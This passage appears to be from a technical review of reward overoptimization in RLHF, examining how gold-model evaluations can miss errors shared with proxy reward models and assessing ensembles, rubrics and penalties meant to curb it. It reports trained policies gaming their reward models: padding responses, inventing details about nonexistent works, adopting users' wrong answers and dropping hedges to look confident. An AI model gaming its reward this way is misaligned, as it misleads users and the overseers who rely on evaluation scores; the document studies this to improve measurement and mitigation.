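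Another check is whether a different evaluator supports the same conclusion. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model from a different family, to judge the 1-billion-parameter policies from five training methods. The methods ranked in the same order, but every win rate fell, by 3 to 22 percentage points.

Under Skywork, the gold model, the initial policy won 15.7% of comparisons, and ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 21.0%. Under Gemma, the same trained policy won 13.3%. Gemma may be a stricter judge, or the policies may have learned preferences peculiar to Skywork. Judging the initial policy with Gemma would help separate these explanations, but the published comparison omits it. If the initial policy also won about 15% under Gemma, then ordinary training made the summaries slightly worse, as judged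 by Gemma, while raising their win rate under Skywork.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) goes further by repeating its experiment with a second reward model as the ground truth. Skywork, previously one of the reward models used to train the policies, swaps roles with ArmoRM, the original ground truth. The researchers also measure win rates with a GPT judge on the same 500 prompts. Repeating the whole experiment is a stronger test than rejudging the final policies because it also shows whether the conclusion depends on which model was the ground truth during the experiment.

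Using a second evaluator does not always produce a clear result. Raychev and colleagues tried a different learned judge in a small follow-up and found the results inconclusive overall.

### Tests on late-stage responses

The most direct way to test a gold model under heavy optimization would be to have people compare pairs of responses from late in training, then check whether the gold model's scores match their choices as often as at the start of training.

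Most experiments omit this test, including the 2022 experiment and the Cambridge replication. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* includes a more realistic test, but uses a language model in place of people. AlpacaFarm comes closer, because people also judged its trained policies.

Testing 500 pairs from the start of training and 500 from the end would cost $220 at the earlier estimate of 22 cents per comparison. When agreement is between 70% and 80%, the margin of error on the change in agreement is about five and a half percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall as large as the proxy's drop from 76% to 58%. Cost therefore doesn't explain why experimenters rarely check a few hundred of the gold model's judgments.

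### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria, and a response's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini grading its responses against rubrics. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on 1,000 questions from HealthBench-Hard, a separate benchmark with physician-written rubrics. GPT-4o mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the same responses against these rubrics. GPT-4o mini's grades were the proxy score and Claude's were the gold score, so the two scores differ only in the judge.

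The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. Much of the gap between them did not come from optimization, since the proxy score was already 29 percentage points higher early in training. But the gap grew to 44 points while the gold score fell, which is evidence of overoptimization because a judge that is always equally lenient or strict cannot produce this pattern.

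Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a judge whose errors change as the policy changes could produce this result, so they also examined individual criteria and responses. At the end of the comparison, GPT-4o mini accepted and Claude rejected 41.5% of all criteria, while the reverse happened for 2.5%. A strict gold judge could also cause this imbalance. The responses are more convincing evidence, because late in training they consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

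The best argument for rubrics is that anyone can inspect them. A physician can read a criterion and a response and decide whether the judge was right, whereas a reward model's score of 1.4 gives them nothing to check. But a rubric does not measure any quality it does not list. Also, unlike in a standard gold-model experiment, Claude's grades do not train the proxy, so the experimenter cannot study how the proxy improves with more gold labels.

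Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o mini. If each grading call uses 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, grading all of the roughly 600,000 training responses in the team's parallel experiment on science questions would cost about $8,000 with Claude and $370 with GPT-4o mini. Grading only the 703 test responses every 20 steps would cost about $300 with Claude. An expensive evaluator is therefore practical if it only measures the policy at intervals and does not supply the training reward.

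### Expert models

A strong language model can also replace a scarce human expert. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. They also trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment research experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. For each response, the expert writes a detailed assessment and a score. The proxy starts from the same model as the policy and learns to reproduce the expert's assessments.

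The written assessments give the proxy much more information than a preference label does. A proxy trained only on the expert's scores overoptimized sooner than one trained on the full assessments. With the full assessments, the proxy matched the gains from training directly on the expert's scores using about one-third as many expert samples in the story experiment and one-tenth as many in the research experiment. These results are the strongest argument for using an expert model, particularly where human experts would also write comments. They apply less to ordinary RLHF, where labellers only choose between two responses.

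An expert model is a noisier measure than a reward model. When Claude Opus 4.1 graded a story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. Averaging about 20 gradings per story would reduce that to 1 point. Averages over many stories need fewer gradings of each story. The noise is also small compared with the 39 points the average score gained when the policy trained directly on the expert's scores.

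That direct training also revealed a limit of the expert as a gold evaluator. When training went on too long, the policy's responses lost their variety, and Ye and Benton stopped the runs by hand. The expert reads one story at a time, so it can't penalize a story for being nearly identical to hundreds of others. Training a policy directly on the gold score and reading the results is therefore a useful test of any gold evaluator, because it reveals flaws that an experiment with a proxy could miss.

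### Verifiable answers

For some tasks, a program can compare an answer with a known correct one. This removes errors of judgment from the gold score if the answer key is right. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a proxy that rewarded only citations, legal vocabulary and length. They tested the policy on 320 questions with known answers.

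The share of correct answers fell from 50% to 7%, mostly because the answers went missing. The proxy kept rewarding extra length, responses grew until they reached the limit of 256 tokens, and the required answer line at the end was cut off or never written. The reported rates imply the following counts:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 160 | 23 |
| Wrong | 128 | 12 |
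| No readable answer | 32 | 285 |
| Share correct | 50% | 7% |
| Share correct among readable answers | 56% | 66% |
| Average with +1 for correct, −1 for wrong, 0 for missing | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The three scoring rules lead to very different conclusions about the same responses. The first shows a collapse, the second a possible improvement based on only 35 answers, and the third a small decline from a low starting point. With verifiable answers, the experimenter can tell whether an answer is right but still has to decide how to score a missing one. The policy may have learned to avoid answering or may have run out of space, and Sahoo and Shenk could not tell which without testing it at a higher length limit. Checking only the answer also leaves the explanation unscored, so a response with a correct "yes" and an invented court case would receive full marks.

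Verifiable answers are best suited to tasks where the result is nearly all that matters, such as calculations. They cannot replace a gold model for judging tone, helpfulness or the quality of a story.

Questions with known answers can test a learned gold model. Wang and colleagues asked their initial and optimized policies 300 factual questions, sometimes suggesting a wrong answer in the prompt. The proxies gave about the same reward whether or not a response adopted the wrong answer. For both initial and optimized policies, the gold models scored responses that adopted it lower, by 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations depending on the policy.

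## Errors that proxy and gold models share

The test with suggested wrong answers exposed the proxies' mistake only because the gold models did not share it. When both models overrate the same kind of response, a policy that learns to write such responses raises both scores, and the experiment records an improvement.

### How errors come to be shared

Most directly, the proxy is trained on the gold model's labels and so learns the gold model's mistakes along with its sound preferences. Labels can also pass on less obvious traits. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) describes experiments in which biased judges transmitted behavioural traits to neutral student models through preference labels alone.

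Pretraining can also lead proxy and gold models to share errors. Both start as language models trained on text from many of the same websites, so they can make the same error even if neither has learned from the other's labels. The risk is greater if they belong to the same model family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they shared a developer or base architecture, or were similar in size. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more on their errors, so a more accurate gold model's errors are not necessarily more independent of the proxy's.

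In the 2022 OpenAI experiment, every model came from the GPT-3 family, so the proxy and gold models could share errors in all these ways. The Cambridge replication used Pythia proxies and a LLaMA gold model, which removes the family connection. No gold-model experiment can rule out the first way, because the design requires training the proxy on the gold model's labels.

### Independent noise and shared error

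Gao and colleagues analysed a simple case in which the proxy reward $P$ equals the gold reward $G$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both parts are normally distributed with mean 0, the expected gold reward of responses with proxy reward $p$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid P = p] = p\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

With a gold variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.5, two-thirds of any proxy gain is a gain in gold score and the rest is noise. The same formula holds approximately for noise with other distributions if the noise stays within narrow bounds. Under this formula, the gold score rises whenever the proxy score does. The measured gold scores fell, so Gao and colleagues concluded that their proxies must also have had errors of another kind.

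The formula treats the gold reward as the truth. To drop that assumption, let $H$ be the true quality of a response, $S$ an error that both models make, and $E$ an error that only the proxy makes:

$$G = H + S, \qquad P = H + S + E$$

If the three parts are independent and normal with mean 0, selection on the proxy divides the gain among them in proportion to their variances:

$$\mathbb{E}[H \mid P = p] = p\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(H)}{\mathrm{Var}(H)+\mathrm{Var}(S)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

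Suppose the variances are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. When selection raises the proxy score by 2, the gold score rises by 1.5 and true quality by 1.0. The experimenter sees a proxy–gold gap of 0.5, but the proxy score has risen by 1.0 more than true quality. The second column below shows the effect of a larger proxy that copies the gold model more closely, reducing the variance of $E$ to 0.1.

| | Variance of $E$ is 0.5 | Variance of $E$ is 0.1 |
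|---|---|---|
| Gain in proxy score | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Gain in gold score | 1.50 | 1.88 |
| Gain in true quality | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Proxy–gold gap | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Proxy gain minus gain in true quality | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The better proxy cuts the measured gap by three-quarters but the real gap by only a quarter. The experiment detects a share $\mathrm{Var}(E)/(\mathrm{Var}(S)+\mathrm{Var}(E))$ of the total overstatement, which is half in the first column and a sixth in the second. This explains the warning by Gao and colleagues that their method underestimates overoptimization most when the proxy is close to the gold model in size.

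In this linear case, the shared error hides part of the gap, but true quality never falls. True quality can fall only if the error grows faster than quality does. Suppose optimization lengthens responses by $L$ hundred words and changes true quality by $L - L^2/4$, the gold score by $L - L^2/8$, and the proxy score by $L$. True quality peaks at 200 extra words, but the gold score keeps rising until 400, where true quality is back at its starting value. An experimenter who picked the policy with the best gold score would therefore pick one no better than the initial policy.

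*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that experimenters cannot detect a shared error from the scores without outside evidence or further assumptions. For any set of scores, one can raise the assumed true quality of some responses, lower that of others to balance, and change every model's error on each response by the opposite amount. The scores stay the same, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two cases. In the riddle from the 2022 experiment, both models scored the pothole above the sponge, and only someone who knows the answer can tell that they were wrong.

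### Disagreement as a warning sign

Ensembles have the same limitation. Suppose that each of $J$ reward models has an error consisting of a part $c$ that they all share and a part $u$ of its own, and that these parts are independent. Afrin and Shihab give the variance of the averaged reward's error and the expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the models' rewards around their mean:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

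If the shared and independent parts of a reward model's error each have a variance of 0.5, the model's total error has a variance of 1.0. Averaging five models lowers this to 0.6, and adding more models cannot lower it below 0.5. The expected disagreement among the five is 0.4, and would stay 0.4 if the shared error were ten times as large. A penalty on disagreement, like the one in the Cambridge study, therefore acts only on the independent error, which averaging already reduces.

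An early experiment suggested that reward models with a common origin share much of their error. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) fine-tuned ensembles from a single pretrained language model on human comparisons of summaries. The members differed in the starting values of their final layer and in which comparisons they trained on. Gleave and Irving hoped to need fewer labels by choosing comparisons on which the members disagreed, since these should teach the ensemble most. With a budget of 4,096 labels, this worked no better than choosing at random.

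To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained an "oracle" on the full set of human labels, used it to label the data for new ensembles, and measured how far each ensemble's predictions were from the oracle's. The oracle was essentially a gold model, seven months before the OpenAI experiment, although they did not optimize a policy. The correlation between error and disagreement among ensemble members was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than 13% of the variation in error. They suspected that the members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model. The test also missed any mistake that the ensemble shared with the oracle, because error was measured against the oracle's predictions.

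### Five pretraining runs

In *Helping or Herding?* (December 2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google tested this suspicion directly by pretraining the T5 language model five times at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five runs differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each size and task.

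The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without contradicting them. The first two used human preference labels, and the third used data on whether one text follows from another. For each size and task, the 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary held-out data, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point on the two preference tasks.

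Optimization revealed differences that this test had missed. The researchers used each reward model to pick the best of 64 Reddit summaries, then scored its picks with the other reward models.

| Size of the reward models | Before selection | Winner's score from the model that chose it | From models with the same pretraining seed | From models with other pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220M | 0.60 | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
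| 770M | 0.79 | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| 3B | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

Evaluators that shared a pretraining seed with the reward model that selected the responses scored those responses higher than other evaluators did. At 3 billion parameters, the selecting model's overstatement was 0.25 when measured by a same-seed evaluator and 0.53 when measured by one from another seed. Across the three model sizes, same-seed evaluators detected between 27% and 47% of the overstatement that different-seed evaluators detected. The difference between the two groups' scores also grew with optimization, from 0.09 at n = 2 to 0.28 at n = 64 for the largest models.

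Even the larger gap probably understates overoptimization. Models from different seeds still have the same architecture, human labels and source of pretraining text, so they can share errors that none of these comparisons detect. Eisenstein and colleagues raise a similar objection to the 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split their human labels in half to train separate reward models. Both sets of reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data, so the gap between their scores may understate how far the policies had overoptimized.

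### What ensembles fixed

The researchers next built two kinds of five-member ensemble, one whose members shared a pretraining seed and differed only in fine-tuning, and one whose members each had a different pretraining seed. They evaluated the results with a larger T5 reward model, which predicted the human preference labels better than any of the smaller models. Because this model was trained on the same labels as the smaller ones and might share their errors, they also used PaLM-2, a general language model not trained on those labels. PaLM-2 compared each pair of responses eight times in each order, and the researchers took the majority verdict.

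The larger T5 model's scores gave the following win rates for best-of-n against the initial policy. The reward models have 3 billion parameters, and each ensemble averages its members' rewards.

| Task | Single reward model | Ensemble, one pretraining seed | Ensemble, five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, n = 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant replies, n = 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

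Both kinds of ensemble helped, but those with varied pretraining helped more. The method of combining the rewards made little difference, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it. PaLM-2 also preferred the ensembles' choices to those of single models on both tasks, although it showed no significant preference between the two kinds of ensemble for assistant replies. Ensembles brought only small gains on news summaries, where the policies learned to write very short ones that every reward model scored highly.

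PPO moves the policy much further, so it is a harder test of the ensembles. The next table shows the larger T5 model's average score for Reddit summaries after training with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.03 or a weaker 0.01. The ensembles again use the mean.

| Size of the reward models | Single reward model | Ensemble, one pretraining seed | Ensemble, five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220M | −0.46 to −1.78 | −0.46 to −1.31 | −0.34 to −0.82 |
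| 770M | 1.51 to 1.43 | 1.66 to 1.56 | 1.85 to 2.04 |
| 3B | 1.59 to 1.73 | 2.09 to 2.36 | 2.00 to 2.37 |

With the smallest reward models, weakening the penalty made the summaries worse in all three columns, so even the most varied ensemble failed to prevent overoptimization. With the middle size, only the ensemble with five pretraining seeds avoided a decline. With the largest models, no scores fell.

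Win rates judged by PaLM-2 were less favourable, and in some cases they fell at high KL where the T5 evaluator's scores did not indicate a problem. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that an evaluator trained on the same preference data as the reward models can overestimate a policy's quality. The shared-error model predicts this disagreement between evaluators, but PaLM-2's preferences may also differ from those of the human labellers, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The researchers did not ask people to judge the optimized policies.

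These results are more negative than those of the Cambridge study, which concluded that cautious ensembles with a small KL penalty remove overoptimization. The type of evaluation may explain some of the difference. The Cambridge proxies learned from the gold model's labels, so the gold score could reveal only errors of type $E$. In the example above, an ensemble that removed $E$ completely would close the proxy–gold gap, but a proxy gain of 2 would still overstate the gain in true quality by 0.67. The random errors in the Cambridge labels may also have favoured ensembles. The two studies also used different models and training lengths, so shared error cannot be assumed to explain the whole difference.

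### Faults that no ensemble caught

Eisenstein and colleagues read the policies' responses to see what the ensembles still rewarded, and identified five changes that PPO had produced. They then tracked each change while training policies against an ensemble with five pretraining seeds and against each of its members.

After training against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's responses had the list format the researchers searched for, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human preference data. The Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the original post. The news summaries became shorter and fewer of them included numbers, because a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer possible errors.

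The human labels only partly explain these habits. People slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries and slightly more copying, and the policies greatly exaggerated both preferences. But lists were equally common among the responses people chose and rejected, so the policies' tendency to write lists must have come from somewhere else, such as pretraining or the way the reward models extrapolate. Three of the five ensemble members produced list rates of about 50% when used alone, and that was enough to produce the same rate under the ensemble's average.

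These counts show that the policies had moved far outside the range of the labelled responses and that the ensemble's rewards did not prevent this. The counts alone do not show that quality fell, since more lists or longer summaries are not always worse. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members give usefully different scores to borderline cases similar to their training data, but extrapolate in the same direction when responses are very different from it.

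A gold model can easily have the same biases. The AlpacaFarm gold model, for example, has probably learned its crowdworkers' preference for lists. If a policy scored by this model filled its answers with lists, its gold score would probably rise, at least at first.

### Preferences inherited from pretraining

The T5 experiment varied only the random seed. Reward models from different families differ more, and some of these differences remain after training on identical preference labels. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They gave each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer.

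The researchers used word lists from psychology to compare how the models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", and words about relationships, such as "friends". Llama-based models ranked the achievement words higher than Gemma-based models did, and the relationship words lower. The pattern reversed when the questions asked for the worst thing ever. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found a similar difference between two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The Llama-based model's top answers were variations of "Freedom", while the Gemma-based model's were variations of "Love". The original language models already showed the same contrast in the probabilities they gave these words, before any preference training.

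To measure how well preference labels remove such leanings, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the two shrank during the first third of training, then stabilized without disappearing. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. In a further test, Qwen models still differed from the other two families after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's two reward models, trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, also still differed strikingly, though their training method deliberately preserved part of the original language model.

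Most proxies in gold-model experiments learn from fewer labels than this. The OpenAI proxies had 90,000 and the Cambridge ones 46,000. If a Gemma proxy learns from a Llama gold model, the leanings it keeps from Gemma count as proxy error and widen the measured gap. If the proxy and gold models are both based on Llama, they start with similar leanings, which are part of $S$ and so are left out of the measured gap. An experimenter could therefore measure a smaller gap just by choosing both models from one family. This is an inference from the reward models' preferences, because Christian and colleagues did not optimize a policy against them, and their main tests used single-token answers.

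### When the policy and the proxy are related

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether a policy can exploit a proxy more easily if both come from the same pretrained model. They built policies and proxies with 1 to 2 billion parameters from Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each family's policies wrote a third of the responses in the proxies' preference data, so no family's writing was overrepresented. In the main comparison, they trained the Qwen proxies on less data so that all three families' proxies predicted the gold labels about equally well.

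The researchers put all rewards on a common scale and measured the gap between proxy and gold rewards. On average, proxies overrated responses from their own model family by about 0.11 standard deviations more than responses from other families. This favouritism was already present in single responses, before any selection, and hardly changed up to best-of-256. It was 0.13 after reinforcement learning moved the policies 4 nats from their starting point. When the researchers controlled for gold reward, the favouritism remained for Qwen and Llama but not for OLMo.

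A constant bonus for one family does little harm during optimization, because every candidate response from the policy receives it and the ranking stays the same. A bonus would matter if it grew as the policy learned to exploit it. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated the share of each proxy gain that did not appear in the gold models' scores. Under best-of-n with matched proxies, this share was only 0.6 percentage points higher when the policy and proxy were related. Under reinforcement learning at 4 nats, the difference was 0.2 points, but the margin of error was about 10 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

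The amount of proxy data had a much larger effect. The unconfirmed share under best-of-64 fell from 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons to 17% for those trained on 80,000. Some of this improvement may have come from the proxies copying the gold models more closely, as in the second column of the shared-error table, but the gold score cannot be used to measure how much.

These findings do not contradict the T5 results, where same-seed generosity grew with n. The T5 experiment compared reward models with one another, whereas Wang and colleagues tested the effect of a relationship between the policy and the proxy. Their data provide only limited evidence about the effect of a relationship between the proxy and the gold model. One of their gold models is based on Qwen and the other on Llama, and each proxy's correlations with the two differed by no more than 0.03. This suggests that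 the proxies did not follow a related gold model much more closely, but the labels came from the average of both gold models, which would tend to hide such an effect.

The proxies learned different mistakes from the same gold models. The researchers asked trained policies about 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that do not exist. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy made up details in 97–100% of cases, while those trained against the Llama proxy did so in 17–30%. The Llama group had instead learned to avoid answering, and left 67–98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. The gold models scored honest uncertainty higher than invention, so the experimenters could see the Qwen proxy's mistake. Reinforcement learning used only one proxy from each family, and the matched Qwen proxies had less training data, so the contrast may not be typical of Qwen and Llama in general.

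### A gain in gold score that judges did not confirm

In the same study, the gold score and outside judges gave conflicting results for a common remedy. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen policies against the Qwen proxy in three ways: with only the usual KL penalty, with an added length penalty, and with an ensemble that used the lower of the rewards from a Qwen and a Llama proxy. Two of Google's Gemma 4 models, from a family unrelated to the policies, then compared the final responses with those of the initial policy on 300 prompts.

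| Training | Gold score | Win rate according to the judges | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added remedy | 1.67 | 66.6% | 424 |
| Length penalty | 1.27 | 60.4% | 152 |
| Two-proxy ensemble | 1.78 | 61.4% | 728 |

The length penalty made the policy worse according to both the gold score and the judges. The ensemble raised the gold score and roughly halved the share of the proxy gain that was not reflected in the gold scores, but according to the judges it did worse than no remedy. A researcher with only gold scores would have called it a success.

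One possible explanation is that the two proxies and the gold models all overrate some feature of these much longer responses. The gold models scored the shorter response higher in 56% of the training pairs, so they do not simply reward length. Within the Qwen policies' own responses, however, the gold score rose slightly with length. The judges could also be wrong, or penalize long answers more than people do. Chance may explain some of the drop too, because the ensemble's win rate is the average of only two training runs, which differed by several percentage points.

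The two gold models share some errors. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the two that Wang and colleagues used as gold. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". A policy that learned to remove such hedges from its wrong answers could therefore raise its gold score while becoming more misleading.

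Fein and colleagues also had a user suggest a wrong answer to questions that the reward model had ranked correctly without the suggestion. The Qwen-based gold model then favoured the wrong answer 24% of the time and the Llama-based one 31%. In the factual test by Wang and colleagues, the gold models penalized this kind of agreement on average, but a policy could still gain on many individual questions by agreeing with the user.

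### How independent outside judges are

Outside judges are useful only to the extent that their errors differ from the gold model's. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how strongly language-model judges' errors correlate on the same preference pairs. On RewardBench, a public test of reward models, leading commercial models were more accurate than open ones but shared more of their remaining errors. The average correlation was 0.42 between commercial judges from different companies and 0.40 between versions of Google's Gemini, so changing the supplier made little difference. Commercial and open judges shared fewer errors with each other than with others of their own type, which is a reason to include both.

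Afrin and Shihab give a formula for how many independent judges a correlated panel is worth:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

Here $J$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.42, five judges are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 2.4. These figures are rough because the formula assumes that all the judges' errors are the same size. They suggest that when several judges support a gold model, the first one or two provide most of the evidence.

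Relying on a single strong judge can also make the proxy and gold models appear to share an error when they don't. If the judge scores a good response 1 point too low, both models will appear to overrate it by 1 point, even if both are right. Afrin and Shihab show that a judge's independent errors look exactly like an error shared by all the models it checks. Two judges whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the models' errors would solve this, since only a real shared error would appear consistently in comparisons with both.

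Such pairs are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab scored the same responses with two reward models from different families. On school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.42. On open-ended prompts, where there is no answer key and an experimenter most needs a reliable judge, it was −0.21.

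## Methods against overoptimization that were tested mainly with gold models

Since 2024, researchers have proposed many ways to prevent overoptimization, and most of the evidence for them comes from gold scores. However, a method can do well in a gold-model test for reasons that would not apply with human labels.

### Ensembles that share an encoder

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, cut the cost of an ensemble by giving all the members the same encoder, the part of the network that turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers called features. Each member has only its own final layer, or head, which turns the features into a reward. With encoder $F$ and heads $w_1, \dots, w_k$, the policy receives the lowest reward:

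$$\hat r(x,y) = \min_i\, w_i^\top F(x,y)$$

The policy and proxy were OPT models with 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model was an OPT model with 6.7 billion. A 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model produces 2,048 features, so each extra head adds about 2,000 parameters, whereas a separate reward model adds 1.3 billion. Under PPO with a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell. Three heads on one encoder corrected this decline and reached about the same gold score as three separate reward models, with one pass over the training data instead of three. Ahmed and colleagues averaged three runs per method and published the comparison as curves.

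The heads can differ only in how they weigh the features. If the encoder gives a repetitive answer almost the same features as a good one, every head will give the two almost the same reward, and taking the minimum will not help. Gleave and Irving found that disagreement among closely related reward models revealed little about their errors on summaries. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that disagreement is more informative on their instructions, which are more varied and open-ended.

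Weight-averaged reward models, also proposed in 2024, average the parameters of several reward models into one. Only that model runs during training, but a single model leaves no disagreement to measure, so the method can only average out the original models' individual errors.

### A penalty on unfamiliar features

A single reward model can also give a warning when a response is unlike its training data. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, calculate this from the features that feed into the head. Let $e$ be the features of a new response and $e_i$ those of each labelled response. The uncertainty of the reward is

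$$U = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top$$

where $b$ sets the overall size and $\lambda$ is a constant that makes $M$ invertible. Suppose there are three features, each labelled response has a value of 1 on one of them and 0 on the others, and $\lambda$ is 1. If 9,999 labelled responses have the first feature, 99 have the second and none has the third, the uncertainty for a new response is $0.01b$ with the first feature, $0.1b$ with the second and $b$ with the third.

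The proof that $U$ bounds the reward model's error assumes an infinitely wide network, so for real models the formula is a heuristic. Zhang and colleagues checked it on assistant dialogues and Reddit summaries, using a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA gold model and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA policy and proxy. The uncertainty generally rose as the gap between the proxy and gold rewards widened, but on the summaries, the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models did not rise steadily with the gap.

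Their training method, AdvPO, optimizes the policy against the least favourable head that is still plausible given the labels. Let $w$ be the fitted head and $g$ the average features of the policy's responses minus those of a set of reference responses, such as summaries written by people. The objective then becomes

$$\max_\pi\; w^\top g - b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g} - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})$$

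AdvPO penalizes less than a method that penalizes each response separately, because it must apply one head to all responses. Suppose half of the policy's responses score +1 on an unfamiliar feature and half score −1, while the references average 0. Separate penalties would reduce the reward of every response. But a single head that lowers the rewards of one half raises those of the other, so the changes cancel in the average and AdvPO subtracts nothing. If all the responses scored +1, AdvPO would apply the full penalty.

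In the gold-model test, PPO overoptimized on both datasets, whereas AdvPO kept a high gold score and a small KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues then trained new policies against reward models fitted to human preferences. They judged the results with a combination of GPT-4 and human labelling, because GPT-4's choices depended too much on the order of the responses.

| AdvPO compared with | Dialogues: better / tie / worse | Summaries: better / tie / worse |
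|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 / 49.0 / 20.0% | 75 / 7 / 18% |
| PPO with the same reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25.0% | 55 / 6 / 39% |
| Ensemble of three with a variance penalty | 43.0 / 26.5 / 30.5% | 77 / 3 / 20% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33.0 / 30.5% | 74 / 9 / 17% |

On summaries, AdvPO leads PPO by 57 percentage points, but by only 16 when PPO also uses the reference responses. The round percentages suggest about 100 comparisons per pair of methods, which would make the margin of error on the 16-point lead about 19 points. The human-assisted test is therefore much stronger evidence for the method as a whole than for the uncertainty penalty.

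### Restriction to supported tokens

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* presents Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), which checks for unfamiliar tokens instead of unfamiliar responses. The proxy keeps its original language-model layer alongside the new reward layer, so it can also estimate $\beta(a \mid s)$, the probability that token $a$ follows text $s$ in its training data. A token counts as supported if this probability exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$, which the researchers set to one in 10,000.

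The penalty enters through PPO's value function. For text $s$ and next token $a$, leading to the longer text $s'$, the training target is

$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if } \beta(a \mid s) > \varepsilon \\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $Q_{\min}$ is lower than any value the policy could obtain. The predicted reward therefore drops sharply at the token where a response leaves the training data, and PPO trains the policy to avoid that token. The policy can still move far from its starting point by using supported tokens, whereas a KL penalty would discourage that movement.

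The BSPO experiments used Alpaca-7B as the policy, three proxy reward models with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and a gold model based on Llama 3 8B. With BSPO, the gold score kept rising for every proxy, while most of the five alternatives, which included a KL penalty and two kinds of ensemble, eventually overoptimized. BSPO worked with thresholds from one in a million to one in 10,000, but the gold score improved more slowly at one in 10 million and one in 1,000.

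In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model directly on the public UltraFeedback preference data and had GPT-4o judge the policies. After 158 steps, the BSPO policy beat the initial policy in 61.5% of comparisons, compared with 51.8% for an ensemble that used the lowest reward and 46.8% for PPO. The paper calls this human evaluation, but GPT-4o was the only judge. GPT-4o is also closely related to GPT-4, which had labelled the preference data.

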